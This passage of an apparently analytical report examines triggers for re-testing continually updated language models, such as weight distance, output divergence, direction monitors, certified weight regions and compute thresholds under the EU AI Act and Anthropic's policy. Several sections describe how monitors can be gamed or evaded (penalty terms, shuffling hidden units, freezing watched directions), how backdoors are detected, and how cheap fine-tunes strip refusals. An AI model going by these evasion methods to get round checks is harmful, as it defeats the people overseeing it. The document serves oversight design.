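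So distance can rank severity only when the kind of training stays the same. Paul also trained adapters on reversed preferences for helpfulness instead of safety. At the same number of steps, the two kinds of adapter had the same norms, but the helpfulness group complied with only 15.3% of harmful requests, with no clear rise as training went on. In a pilot, adapters trained for 600 steps on reversed safety preferences had average norms within 4% of those of harmless adapters. The norm measured how much training had happened, so it tracked harm only where harm rose with training.

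This is a small study by one independent researcher on one model, and the 0.99 was an exploratory finding that Paul hadn't specified in advance. Other work also suggests that the direction of movement matters. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), the loss of safety during harmless fine-tuning was associated with accumulated movement towards particular "danger directions". Total distance combines that movement with the changes from everything else the model learned.

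### Who can check the distance, and how a developer could keep it low

Distance is the easiest trigger quantity to verify for anyone who holds both sets of weights. Two people who run the same formula on the same files get the same answer, and they don't have to make judgements about test questions or graders. A distance of exactly zero guarantees that the weights are the ones the evaluators tested, but no other distance gives a comparable guarantee.

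An auditor without the weights can't use the model's answers to estimate how far the weights have moved. Changed answers suggest changed weights, but different weights can produce the same answers, so no set of answers is enough to determine the distance. An auditor who has the weight files still needs some assurance that they match the model in service.

A developer can also easily keep the distance low without lowering the risk. In the stress test by Lu and colleagues, an ordinary penalty term held the distance steady while the harmful score rose ninefold. A developer could add such a term and truthfully describe it as a way to limit forgetting. A developer could also report only the measure that shows the least change. Reinforcement learning keeps the share of changed weights low, and a change confined to layers with small norms barely affects D. Requiring developers to report D, the largest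 relative distance and the share together would prevent some of these workarounds, but a distance penalty can keep the first two low at once.

### Setting a threshold

A developer could calibrate the threshold by simulating updates before release. It would run several plausible update schedules on copies of the snapshot, using past user data, and save the weights at intervals. It would then run a reduced set of safety tests on each saved copy and record how far the weights had moved when a score first fell by more than an agreed amount. It would set the threshold somewhat below the smallest of these distances, then count how often harmless schedules would have crossed it.

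Suppose the invented model first fails at distances of 14, 20 and 31 in three rehearsals, and the developer sets τ at 7, half the smallest. If a normal day moves the weights by 0.9, the trigger fires after 8 days when the daily updates all point the same way, and after 61 days when they are at right angles to one another. The time between re-tests therefore depends on how consistent the users' feedback is. The calibration also covers only the kinds of data in the rehearsals. Even if all three rehearsals failed at similar distances, a fourth kind of training could make the model fail at 0.9, before the trigger fires.

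A threshold for D doesn't carry over to another model either. If every weight moves by 0.0001, D is 26.5 for a model with 70 billion weights and 8.9 for one with 8 billion. Dividing D by the square root of the number of weights removes the effect of size, but it doesn't make the models equally sensitive to changes in their weights. Even two models with identical behaviour can need different thresholds, since multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the length of every later update.

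Changing the training method causes the same difficulty within a single model. Paul concluded that a monitor of the weights needs separate calibration for each method, after a classifier trained on one kind of adapter rated every adapter of another kind as healthier. The comparison is weak because the second kind had lost the ability to produce coherent text, but the contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning leads to the same advice. A developer who switches between them, or whose model starts learning from a new group of users, would have to repeat the rehearsals before relying on the old threshold.

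## Distance measures that account for direction and effect

Plain distance measures how far the weights have moved, whether or not the movement changes what the model does. A better measure could weight each movement by its effect on the outputs, account for its direction, or replace the radius with a region in which some property provably holds. But someone still has to choose which inputs, directions or properties to check, and these measures can miss changes outside that choice.

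### Output divergence

Output divergence measures how much the current model's output probabilities differ from the snapshot's on the same input. The usual formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p<sub>0</sub> ‖ p<sub>t</sub>) = Σ<sub>y</sub> p<sub>0</sub>(y) ln( p<sub>0</sub>(y) / p<sub>t</sub>(y) )

Here y runs over the possible outputs, p<sub>0</sub> gives the snapshot's probabilities, and p<sub>t</sub> gives the current model's. The result is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

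A model can either refuse a harmful request or comply with it. If the snapshot refuses 90% of the time and the updated model 80%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037 nats. A fall from 50% to 40% gives 0.020 nats, and a fall from 99% to 89% gives 0.081. The same ten-point fall gives a larger divergence when the snapshot almost always refused. That suits a safety rule, because a rise in compliance from 1% to 11% means eleven times as many harmful answers.

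A language model writes one token at a time, so an evaluator adds up the divergence over the tokens of each answer and averages the totals over many prompts. For 1,000 prompts with 500-token answers, the hypothetical 70-billion-weight model and its snapshot together need about 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. Hardware that sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second finishes in about six minutes, so a developer can measure the divergence after every update.

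KL divergence isn't a true distance because it depends on the order of the two models and can violate the triangle inequality. Swapping the models in the first example gives 0.044 instead of 0.037. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of their size. If 30 equal updates point the same way and each version is 0.001 nats from the one before, the last version is roughly 0.9 nats from the snapshot, while adding up the steps gives only 0.03. Comparing each version with the previous one therefore understates drift even more with KL divergence than with plain distance.

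### Fisher-weighted distance

Output divergence has a direct link to movement in the weights. For a small movement δ,

KL(p<sub>0</sub> ‖ p<sub>t</sub>) ≈ ½ δ<sup>T</sup>Fδ = ½ Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> F<sub>ij</sub> δ<sub>i</sub> δ<sub>j</sub>

The Fisher-weighted distance is √(δ<sup>T</sup>Fδ), where δ is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the output probabilities respond to small movements of each weight and each pair of weights. Movement in a direction that doesn't affect the outputs adds nothing to this distance, so it avoids the false alarms that small rescalings cause in plain distance.

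Suppose a model has two weights and refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), where z = 10θ<sub>1</sub> + 0.1θ<sub>2</sub>. At a refusal rate of 90%, F<sub>11</sub> is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10², or 9, and F<sub>22</sub> is 0.0009. Moving either weight by 0.1 gives the same plain distance, but the formula gives a divergence of 0.045 nats for the first weight and 0.0000045 for the second, a ratio of ten thousand.

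The formula becomes inaccurate as the movement grows. Lowering θ<sub>1</sub> by 0.1 cuts the refusal rate to 77%, and the true divergence is 0.059 nats, compared with the formula's 0.045. Lowering it by 0.4 cuts the rate to 14%, and the true divergence is 1.45 nats, twice the formula's 0.72.

The other difficulty is F's size. For the invented model, F would have 4.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> entries, so practitioners usually keep only the diagonal, which has one number per weight. The diagonal leaves out the combined effects of weights. If 100 weights each push z the same way by the same amount, the full formula gives 100 times the diagonal estimate. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a diagonal estimate on random movements of the weights of Qwen3-1.7B. The estimate understated the true drift by a factor of 15.9 for the smallest movements and 383 for the largest,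 and the cause is unclear from the data. In a trained update many weights move together, so the error could be larger than it was for these random movements.

Estimating F and measuring the divergence both require a set of inputs. A developer who has those inputs and both models may as well run the models on them and measure the divergence, which avoids the approximation. Fisher weighting is more useful for designing an update than for deciding whether one calls for a re-test.

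### How well divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns something new. They took a small network that could tell odd digits from even ones and recognise items of clothing, and trained it further on the digits alone. This produced about 500 models per training method, including copies saved midway, and they recorded how much accuracy on clothing each had lost. For each candidate measure, they fitted a quadratic curve to the losses. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

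| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, from the original model to the new one | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, in the opposite direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted distance | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm (the largest stretch the weight change applies to any input) | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

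Output divergence did far better than any measure taken on the weights. Fisher weighting used inputs from the old task to compute F, but it did no better than the spectral norm, which uses no information about the outputs.

Divergence measured on the new task, digits, predicted losses in performance on clothing images. This would be convenient for a re-testing rule, because nobody can list everything a general-purpose model could do before an update, but its developer already has the data it is learning from.

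The relationship was weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, then measured what it had lost on six general benchmarks. R² fell to 0.71, which they attribute to noise in the estimates of divergence and accuracy. They don't know whether the pattern holds at the scale of the largest models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across all its models, methods and datasets, so a straight-line fit would account for about 27% of the variation. It estimated the divergence from 100 examples, and noise may have lowered the correlation, but it also found that forgetting didn't always increase with divergence. A threshold calibrated on one model or training method may therefore not suit another.

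Forgetting also differs from risk. The six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* cover areas such as general knowledge, following instructions and writing code, and none tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Such requests are rare in ordinary use, so an average over ordinary traffic gives them very little weight. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and the refusal rate on those prompts falls from 90% to 14%. This adds 0.000145 nats to the average divergence. A harmless change of tone that adds 0.01 nats on every prompt would raise the average by about 70 times as much.

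A developer can report divergence separately on a set of harmful prompts. This is more sensitive than a pass-or-fail test because it shows refusals weakening before many of them have turned into compliance. But it covers only the prompts in the set, and it can't detect the fragile models that Bakman and colleagues built, whose current outputs gave little sign of what one more training step would do.

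An auditor needs both models' output probabilities to compute the divergence exactly. With text alone, the auditor can ask each question many times and compare refusal rates, but small shifts take far more repetitions to detect. A developer who knows the audit prompts can easily game the measure. Developers already penalise KL divergence during reinforcement learning to keep training stable, and applying the same penalty to the audit prompts would keep the measured divergence low while the model changed on other prompts.

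### The leading directions of a weight change

A change to a weight matrix can also reveal something about what the model has learned, without a list of test questions. Singular value decomposition splits the change into a sum of rank-one patterns:

ΔW = Σ<sub>i</sub> σ<sub>i</sub> u<sub>i</sub> v<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>

The singular vector v<sub>i</sub> is the incoming signal the pattern responds to, u<sub>i</sub> is what it adds to the layer's output, and σ<sub>i</sub> is the pattern's strength. For an incoming signal a, the pattern adds σ<sub>i</sub>(v<sub>i</sub>·a)u<sub>i</sub>. A few patterns with large σ<sub>i</sub> may account for most of the update's effect.

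Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, monitored fine-tuned models without seeing their training data. They subtracted the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and took the 20 strongest output directions of the difference for each of two matrices in every layer. They ran ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and recorded the range of cosine similarities between each direction and the model's activations. The monitor flags a later conversation if any token's similarity to any direction falls outside that direction's range.

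The monitor was tested mainly on models with a backdoor, which comply with harmful requests when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. It was also tested on models trained to suppress certain knowledge or harmful content, where it had to flag questions about the suppressed material.

| Model and training | Relevant conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, low-rank fine-tuning, five types | 66.7% to 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
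| Backdoor, all weights retrained, three types | 93.3% to 100% | 0.56% to 0.60% |
| Backdoor, poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Suppressed knowledge of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Suppressed hazardous biology and cyber knowledge | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Suppressed harmful content ("circuit breaker") | 95.4% | 0.90% |

Detection rates were above 93% in eight of the nine backdoor set-ups. The ninth had a rate of 66.7%, and its secret phrases included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan thought this explained the low rate, but a repeat with unusual phrases raised it only to 69.7%. The weakest result, 36.2%, was for hazardous biology and cyber knowledge, where a safety rule most needs to work.

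The method flags inputs while the model is running. To use it as a trigger for re-testing, a developer could compute ΔW relative to the evaluated snapshot and re-test when the share of flagged conversations exceeds a limit. A single flag can't be the limit, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a service with a million conversations a day would have 5,000 false flags daily. The monitor also widens its normal range after each flagged input, so a new pattern that appears every day soon stops raising flags. The rule would have to keep the range constant for each set of directions or keep a running count of flags.

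A developer could also find out what each new direction does. For three open models, Zhong and Raghunathan processed a million conversations and collected the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring for each direction. They had GPT-5.1 summarise what those conversations had in common. Refusal appeared in the summaries for 5.5% of the directions in Llama 3.1 8B, 5.4% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.6% in OLMo 7B. A developer could label each month's new directions this way and order a re-test if one concerned refusals or dangerous chemistry.

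A label can only describe behaviour that occurs in the conversations, so a backdoor gets no label if nobody has typed its trigger phrase. Even without a backdoor, a missing label is weak evidence that behaviour hasn't changed. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the sampled OLMo training examples, but no direction had a political label. The paper suggests that the data may not have changed the model's behaviour. That is possible, but the method can't distinguish it from a change the method missed.

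The auditor needs the original and fine-tuned weights and a large sample of conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that someone who knows the method can evade it by shuffling the fine-tuned model's hidden units, so that subtracting the original weights no longer gives meaningful directions. They note that shuffling makes the difference between the weights conspicuously large. A plain distance threshold would catch this, so it is worth keeping one alongside the direction monitor.

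### Tracking refusal through updates

The effect of safety training seems to be concentrated in a few directions. Jain and colleagues found in 2024 that safety fine-tuning changes a model's activations most along the leading singular vectors of the weight change. Zhong and Raghunathan build on this work, and their experiments support the finding for one method, circuit breakers. They removed the flagged directions from the circuit-breaker model's activations and added a short prefix to the prompt, which raised the success rate of attacks from 9.6% to 82.1%.

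A developer could follow such a direction from one update to the next. Let W<sub>pre</sub> be a matrix before safety training and W<sub>0</sub> the same matrix in the evaluated snapshot, and let σ, u and v be the strongest pattern in W<sub>0</sub> − W<sub>pre</sub>. After t updates, compute

c<sub>t</sub> = u<sup>T</sup>(W<sub>t</sub> − W<sub>pre</sub>)v / σ

The value c<sub>t</sub> equals 1 at the snapshot and reaches 0 when later updates have cancelled the pattern. If σ is 2 and the updates contribute −0.5 along the pattern, c<sub>t</sub> is 0.75. The calculation takes seconds, and a threshold on c<sub>t</sub> is easier to interpret than a radius because it is a share of the original safety training.

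The detection rates for backdoors don't show how well c<sub>t</sub> would work, because those experiments monitored inputs and not successive updates. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* gives a reason to try it, since it reports an association between lost safety and movement towards "danger directions". But *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* gives a strong reason for caution. In that study, the original behaviour returned while the weight edit stayed almost intact, so a measure like c<sub>t</sub> would have stayed at about 0.996. Lu and colleagues' finding that even randomly chosen rank-one patterns could restore harmful capabilities is another reason for caution. An update can leave the original refusal direction intact and weaken refusals through another one.

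A low c<sub>t</sub> is therefore a good reason to re-test, but a high c<sub>t</sub> does not justify delaying a re-test. A developer could also easily game the measure by freezing the watched directions and letting everything else change.

### Certifying a region of weights

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) replaces the radius with a certified region called a locally invariant domain. This is a computed set of weights around the current model, and a chosen property holds for every member of the set. If the region were used as a trigger, the model would need a re-test as soon as its weights left the set.

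The method needs the trained model, a property with a numerical score, a limit on that score and a sample of labelled examples. The property might be that the error rate on a task stays below 10%. The region is usually a box, with a lower and upper limit for each weight, to keep the problem manageable.

The method then computes the worst result anywhere in the box without testing each point. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, the output lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The method passes such ranges through each layer in turn to get bounds on the final outputs, then uses these bounds to calculate the highest possible error rate. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the model normally. An optimiser enlarges the box while penalising any breach of the limit, and a final check certifies the result. In the experiments, the researchers clipped each later update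 to keep the model inside the box.

The guarantee covers every set of weights in the box, whatever data or training method produced it. This is far stronger than anything a plain radius offers, and no penalty term or choice of data can defeat it. It does concern an average over one distribution of inputs, though, and the sample only estimates that average. For an error rate, the estimate needs a margin of

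√( ln(1/β) / 2N )

where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and β = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so certifying an error rate below 10% requires a worst case of 6.1% or less on the sample. With 10,000 examples the margin is 1.2 points.

A guarantee about average behavior gives limited protection against someone who chooses the inputs. A model certified to refuse at least 95% of a set of harmful prompts may still answer up to 5% of them, and an attacker will look for those. The certificate also doesn't apply to prompts drawn from a different distribution, such as a new style of jailbreak.

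The tests involved small models or small parts of large ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified only one network in full, a handwritten-digit classifier with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. For an 18-layer image network, they certified only the classifier at the end. In the language experiments, they took fixed text representations from models such as OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and certified a single linear layer that used them to detect hate speech or classify sentiment. They never certified a language model that writes text. The certified property in each case was accuracy on an earlier task, although the definition also allows a measure of safety.

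The method is hard to apply to larger models mainly because the bounds become loose. If a layer subtracts a signal between 1.8 and 2.2 from itself, the result is always zero, but the range calculation treats the two copies as independent and gives −0.4 to 0.4. Such errors build up in deeper and wider networks. To keep the worst case within the limit, the optimiser has to make the ranges in the early layers very narrow, so those layers hardly change.

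In one set-up of the digit experiments, the model reached only 20% accuracy on the second task when it had to stay inside an ordinary box. Using some data from the future task to help shape the box raised the average to 73%, but a developer whose model learns from live users doesn't have that data in advance.

An auditor with the weights could easily check whether a model is still in the certified region by comparing each weight with two limits. This trigger would be hard to game for the certified property. If a weight moves outside its limits, the proof no longer applies, but the property may still hold. With 70 billion weights and near-frozen early layers, an ordinary update would almost certainly move at least one weight outside its limits, so the trigger would require a re-test every day. It would be more practical to confine learning to a small final component, certify that component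 and fully re-evaluate the model if any other part changes.

### Updates that leave the released file unchanged

*In-Cell Learning* also confines each weight to an interval, but it preserves the released file instead of a behaviour. Developers often distribute models in a four-bit format, which stores each weight as one of 16 codes and a scale shared with neighbouring weights. Many values round to the same code. If the available values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, anything between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2, so an update can raise a weight from 0.2 to 0.24 without changing its stored code.

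Liu and colleagues train only these small offsets. The weight users receive is the released value plus M × tanh(q), where M is the distance from the released value to the nearer edge of the interval, minus a small margin, and q is the quantity training adjusts. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, training can't push the weight out of its interval. The operator ships the offsets as a separate file and can remove the update by discarding that file.

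A check that rounded every constrained weight again, up to 24 billion in one model, produced codes that matched the release in every run but two. In each of those two runs, a single weight out of 1.4 billion had left its interval after six updates in a row.

The operator can therefore always recover the exact file that evaluators tested, without relying on an estimate of how far each weight can have moved. Liu and colleagues state that they don't claim the original validation applies to the updated model, which computes a different function. In one eight-billion-weight model, the first update left every released code unchanged, yet the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, fell by 8.2 points. After six updates, during which the weights were rounded to new codes twice, the total drop was 13.7 points. Perplexity on LAMBADA, a measure of how badly the model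 predicts the text of stories, had risen from 22 to 56. An unconstrained version of the same training lost 14.5 points on HellaSwag but did about ten points better on LAMBADA, so the intervals gave no clear protection. In another experiment, clipping a failed training run back into its intervals still left perplexity at about two million.

A developer could easily game a badly worded rule by truthfully reporting that the released file is bit-for-bit identical while serving a model with new knowledge and different behaviour. Any distance or divergence has to be computed from the weights the model runs on, including the offsets.

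In the eight-billion-weight sequences, each task left 28% to 36% less room in the intervals for the next. To restore the room, the operator rounds the updated weights to new codes and issues a new file. The new file marks a definite point at which to re-test, but its timing doesn't track risk well. In the eight-billion-weight sequence, more than half of the loss on HellaSwag came with the first task, before the operator issued any new file.

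The number of changed codes is also a poor guide to how much performance a renewal loses. Across five renewals, scores on a set of four benchmarks fell by an average of 0.8 points, and a renewal that changed 1.2% of the codes lowered them about as much as one that changed 34.6%. Liu and colleagues leave open whether an operator can repeat the process indefinitely, since the scales kept growing through nine renewals without levelling off. They wrote mainly facts into the model. They expect the same intervals to have room for changed behaviour, which would matter more for safety, but they haven't tested this.

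## Triggers based on the compute spent on updates

Every measure described so far requires the model's weights, its outputs or both. Cumulative update compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used for updates since the evaluated snapshot, can be calculated from training records alone, which developers keep anyway to plan and pay for their hardware. Regulators and developers have already set thresholds in arithmetic operations. However, the compute an update uses depends on how much data the model processes, and hardly at all on what the model learns from it.

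### Counting the operations in an update

The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers. When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as many operations. That makes six per weight per token:

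C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation for large "dense" language models, which use all their weights on every token. D includes repeated passes over the same text. In one of the Commission's examples, the developer trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

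For the invented 70-billion-weight model, the original training on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A daily update on 50 million tokens takes 2.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.

Low-rank adaptation takes about two-thirds as much compute as full retraining on the same data, even with a rank-one adapter that trains a tiny fraction as many weights. It skips calculating changes to the frozen weights, but it still has to pass signals backward through them, so it needs about four operations per weight per token instead of six.

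The Commission also accepts an estimate from hardware records:

C = N × L × H × U

An auditor can estimate the compute spent on an update as N × L × H × U, where N is the number of processors, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of each processor in operations per second, and U is the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 370,000 processor-hours at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation come to about 6.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. This estimate and the one from token counts come from different records, so an auditor can check one against the other without needing the weights or the text of any user's conversation.

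Either estimate may be rough, because the European Commission asks only that providers believe their figure is accurate to within 30%. For the invented model's original training, 30% is 1.89 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the same compute as 90,000 daily updates. A re-testing rule therefore needs a separate count of the compute spent on updates, because the error from subtracting two estimates of the model's total could be much larger than the updates themselves.

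### What reinforcement learning adds

The formula covers only the training step. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts at a task, which a program or another model grades, and then trains on some or all of them. Generating or reading a token takes about two operations per weight.

Suppose the hypothetical model generates 500 million tokens of attempts and trains on the best tenth. Generation takes 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and training takes 2.1 × 10<sup>19</sup>. If a grader of the same size reads every attempt, grading adds another 7 × 10<sup>19</sup>. The total is then nearly eight times what 6 × P × D gives for the 50 million training tokens.

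The Commission's broader definition, which it uses for the most advanced models, includes compute spent on discarded attempts. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10. The definition excludes compute spent on training a separate grading model, and on evaluations and experiments whose results the developer uses only as lessons. For less advanced models, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changes in the weights. The two definitions could give very different totals for the same reinforcement learning run.

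### The European Commission's one-third guideline

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it. Under the Commission's indicative criterion, another company that modifies the model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects a change of that size to alter the model significantly. It chose a ratio because training a larger model on the same text takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would apply unequally to models of different sizes.

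The one-third criterion applies only to these downstream modifiers, so a developer could update its own model every day without triggering it. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the final text with an earlier draft, notes that the original provider's later work on a model never creates a new model, even after release. The provider of a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models, must instead assess that risk continuously.

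The original provider is subject to one compute threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of cumulative training compute, above which the Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk. A provider whose model is below the threshold must keep tracking the model's cumulative compute throughout its life, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will.

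Even for a downstream company, crossing one-third doesn't always require safety testing. The new provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. It must evaluate the model for systemic risk only if the model is classified as posing such risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the high threshold is meant to spare most companies that fine-tune models from a provider's duties. That is a reasonable way to decide who takes on those duties, but it gives no reason to think that changes below one-third are safe.

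The April 2025 draft set a much lower threshold, about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP whatever the size of the original model, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The final guidelines use a fixed threshold only when the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the compute used to train the original model. That threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for any other. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents these fallback values as if they were the main rule, which would lower the invented model's threshold by a factor of about 63.

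The one-third figure appears to be unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines but mentions no new threshold for modifiers. The publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its power to fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

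### How long the invented model would take to reach a threshold

If a downstream company carried out the daily updates to the invented model, it would reach the threshold of one-third of the original training compute (2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) after 100,000 days, or about 274 years. The table compares this with the other thresholds.

| Threshold | Update compute needed (FLOP) | Time at one update a day |
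|---|---|---|
| April 2025 draft | 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 143 days |
| Fallback when the original compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4.3 years |
| One-third of the original compute | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 274 years |
| Total of 10<sup>25</sup>, including original training | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 483 years |

A company that can't find out how much compute the original training took would become a provider within five years. A competitor that knows the figure and makes the same updates would in practice never become one, even though the updates carry the same risk.

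Some products could reach the one-third threshold. It corresponds to a third of the tokens used in the original training, or 5 trillion tokens for the invented model. Cursor collects billions of tokens for each cycle of updates, and a product that trained on 2 billion every five hours would reach 5 trillion in about 17 months. But it would go through about 2,500 updates before its first re-test.

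### Effective compute and Anthropic's fourfold rule

Raw compute doesn't account for better methods. If a developer finds a way to get the same improvement from half the data, the compute count halves even though the model has changed just as much. Effective compute is meant to correct this by converting the measured improvement into the extra compute the old method would have needed to produce it.

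Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines an increase of K in effective compute as a performance gain equivalent to multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. Suppose the baseline model scores 50 on a set of tests, and past experience shows that every doubling of compute adds five points. For a new score of s,

K = 2<sup>(s − 50)/5</sup>

A score of 60 gives K = 4, even if the developer reached it with better data and almost no extra compute.

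Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. If it was, Anthropic had to repeat the comprehensive tests. A model met this standard if its improvement on automated tests in risk-relevant areas was equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if it had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026 and made this decision depend more on judgement.

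Two features of the old rule suit a model that changes after release. Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully tested, so a series of small updates couldn't keep resetting the baseline. The officer in charge could also limit further training to less than a fourfold increase in compute when a model had tested just below a danger threshold. A model with little margin left should have an earlier re-test, which a fixed multiple can't provide.

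The choice between raw and effective compute matters a great deal for the invented model. It would need 900,000 daily updates, or nearly 2,500 years, to quadruple its raw compute, but a single good update could quadruple its effective compute.

In practice, effective compute is a test score converted into units of compute. Calculating it requires running the tests and estimating the scaling trend, so it loses the main advantage of raw compute, which is that the records already exist. Anthropic described effective compute as an open research question and planned to track it during pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. It had no metric for gains from fine-tuning and counted those in calendar time instead. Most updates after release are closer to fine-tuning than to pretraining, so the fourfold rule was least developed for the kind of update a continually learning model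 would mostly receive.

Averaging across subjects can also hide a gain. Anthropic planned to combine datasets from areas such as coding and science. Suppose the tests cover ten equally weighted subjects, and the score in one rises by 20 points while the others stay the same. The average rises by two points, so K is 1.3, which doesn't trigger a re-test. Applying the same trend to that subject alone gives K = 16. A developer that uses effective compute as a trigger should calculate it separately for each dangerous capability.

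### Harmful updates that cost almost nothing

Fine-tuning the invented model on 10,000 tokens of harmful examples would take 4.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, which is two billionths of the one-third threshold. A single processor sustaining 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second could do this in about ten seconds.

Several experiments described earlier changed a model's behaviour with very little data. The table shows roughly how much compute it would take to train the invented model on the same amounts of data. The estimates assume 100 tokens per example for the experiment by Bakman and colleagues, 200 tokens and ten passes for the one by Lu and colleagues, and 300 tokens and one pass for the insecure code. The real lengths will differ, but even a tenfold error wouldn't change the conclusion.

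| Training data | Tokens processed | FLOP on the invented model | Share of the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 harmless examples, given to a "fragile" model (Bakman and colleagues) | 3,200 | 1.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 0.00000006% |
| 500 harmful examples (Lu and colleagues) | 1 million | 4.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 0.00002% |
| 6,000 answers with insecure code (Betley and colleagues) | 1.8 million | 7.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 0.00004% |
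| One ordinary daily update | 50 million | 2.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.001% |
| One year of ordinary updates | 18.25 billion | 7.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.37% |

Each of the three experiments would use less compute than one ordinary update. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a threshold low enough to catch the 10,000-token fine-tune would trigger 5,000 full re-evaluations per day of normal learning.

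Compute is also a poor guide to which updates do harm. Paul's adapters trained on reversed safety preferences did more harm than those trained for the same numbers of steps on reversed helpfulness preferences. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment with insecure code, a rank-one adapter did far more damage than full retraining, which takes about 1.5 times as much compute. A trigger based on compute would have rated the more harmful update as smaller.

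### Why compute limits knowledge better than behaviour

Compute works better as a limit on how much a model can have learned than as a sign of whether its refusals have changed. A refusal is a choice among things the model can already do, so a few examples can change it. New knowledge has to come from the update data, and 10,000 tokens, roughly 7,500 words, can't contain much of a technical subject. If a developer has processed only a few thousand tokens since the last assessment, the model can't have absorbed a specialist library.

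The one-third threshold is far too high to make use of this. At 100,000 words per book, 50 million tokens are about 375 books, so one daily update could include the literature of a narrow field. Wilf-Townsend's example of a model learning in a pharmaceutical company's laboratory would need far less than 5 trillion tokens.

A little extra training may also be enough to reveal an ability that a model nearly has. The first version of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2023) put a model in the third safety level if it had certain dangerous capabilities or could gain them through post-training techniques costing less than 1% of its total training cost. If cost is proportional to compute, 1% of the invented model's training is 6.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. That is about a thirty-third of the Commission's threshold and as much compute as 3,000 daily updates use. Anthropic's definition also covered better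 prompts and tools, which can make a model more capable without any update.

Newer experiments suggest that even 1% may be too high for some skills. Fan and colleagues edited weights directly and raised mathematics scores by 6.6 points after a few hours on one processor, and direct weight edits at MIT raised them by about 40 points. Mathematics is not a dangerous capability and is easier to grade than most skills, but both gains are too large to dismiss as changes in style. The claim that large capability gains need a lot of compute is therefore reasonable for new knowledge but much weaker for skills the model can almost perform.

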